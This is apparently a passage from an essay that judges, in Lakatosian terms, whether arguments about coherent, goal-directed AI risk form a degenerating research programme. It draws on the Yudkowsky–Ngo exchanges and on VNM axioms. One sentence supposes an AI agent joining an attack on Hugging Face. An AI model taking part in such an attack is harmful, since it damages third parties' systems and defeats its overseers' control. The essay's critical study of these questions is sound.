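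The case for calling the programme degenerating starts with its largest surprise, which was how much progress came from simply using far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he hadn't foreseen this because he had concentrated on AI that improves itself. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement still held for self-improving AI, and that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that the forecast had also assumed that nothing else would make the argument less relevant, and that this assumption was part of what had failed. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. He was candid, but he reinterpreted the failure without making a new prediction.

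One defender responded similarly to the hot mess research, writing that the link between coherence and the ability to plan doesn't depend on any existing AI system. Coherence, on this view, might appear in larger versions of today's models, in the software around them or in a quite different design. The defender reasonably added that a data centre full of geniuses would have to pursue long and complex goals coherently to get anything useful done. But no experiment on existing systems can refute a forecast that specifies neither a date nor a type of system.

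Critics can also ask which claim the evidence supports. An agent that violates the independence axiom could have joined the attack on Hugging Face for the same reasons as one that satisfies it. If expected utility is the core, the lottery results and the low rate of circular preferences specifically support it, while the discounting results count against it. If the core is the danger of strong optimization, its predictions have done better, but researchers throughout alignment who never used the VNM axioms expected much the same.

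If the core is the need for a theory of agency, the standard Lakatos applied to Carnap, whether the theory solves problems beyond those it created, fits better than successful forecasts. Ngo's 2026 defence of the field relies on breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. The distinction between a preferential gap and indifference is a smaller example that already exists. Philosophers such as Ruth Chang were using it long before Thornley brought it into AI safety, and it suggests an inexpensive experiment in which GPT-4o is offered a choice between the car and $3,000, and the cash is then raised a dollar at a time.
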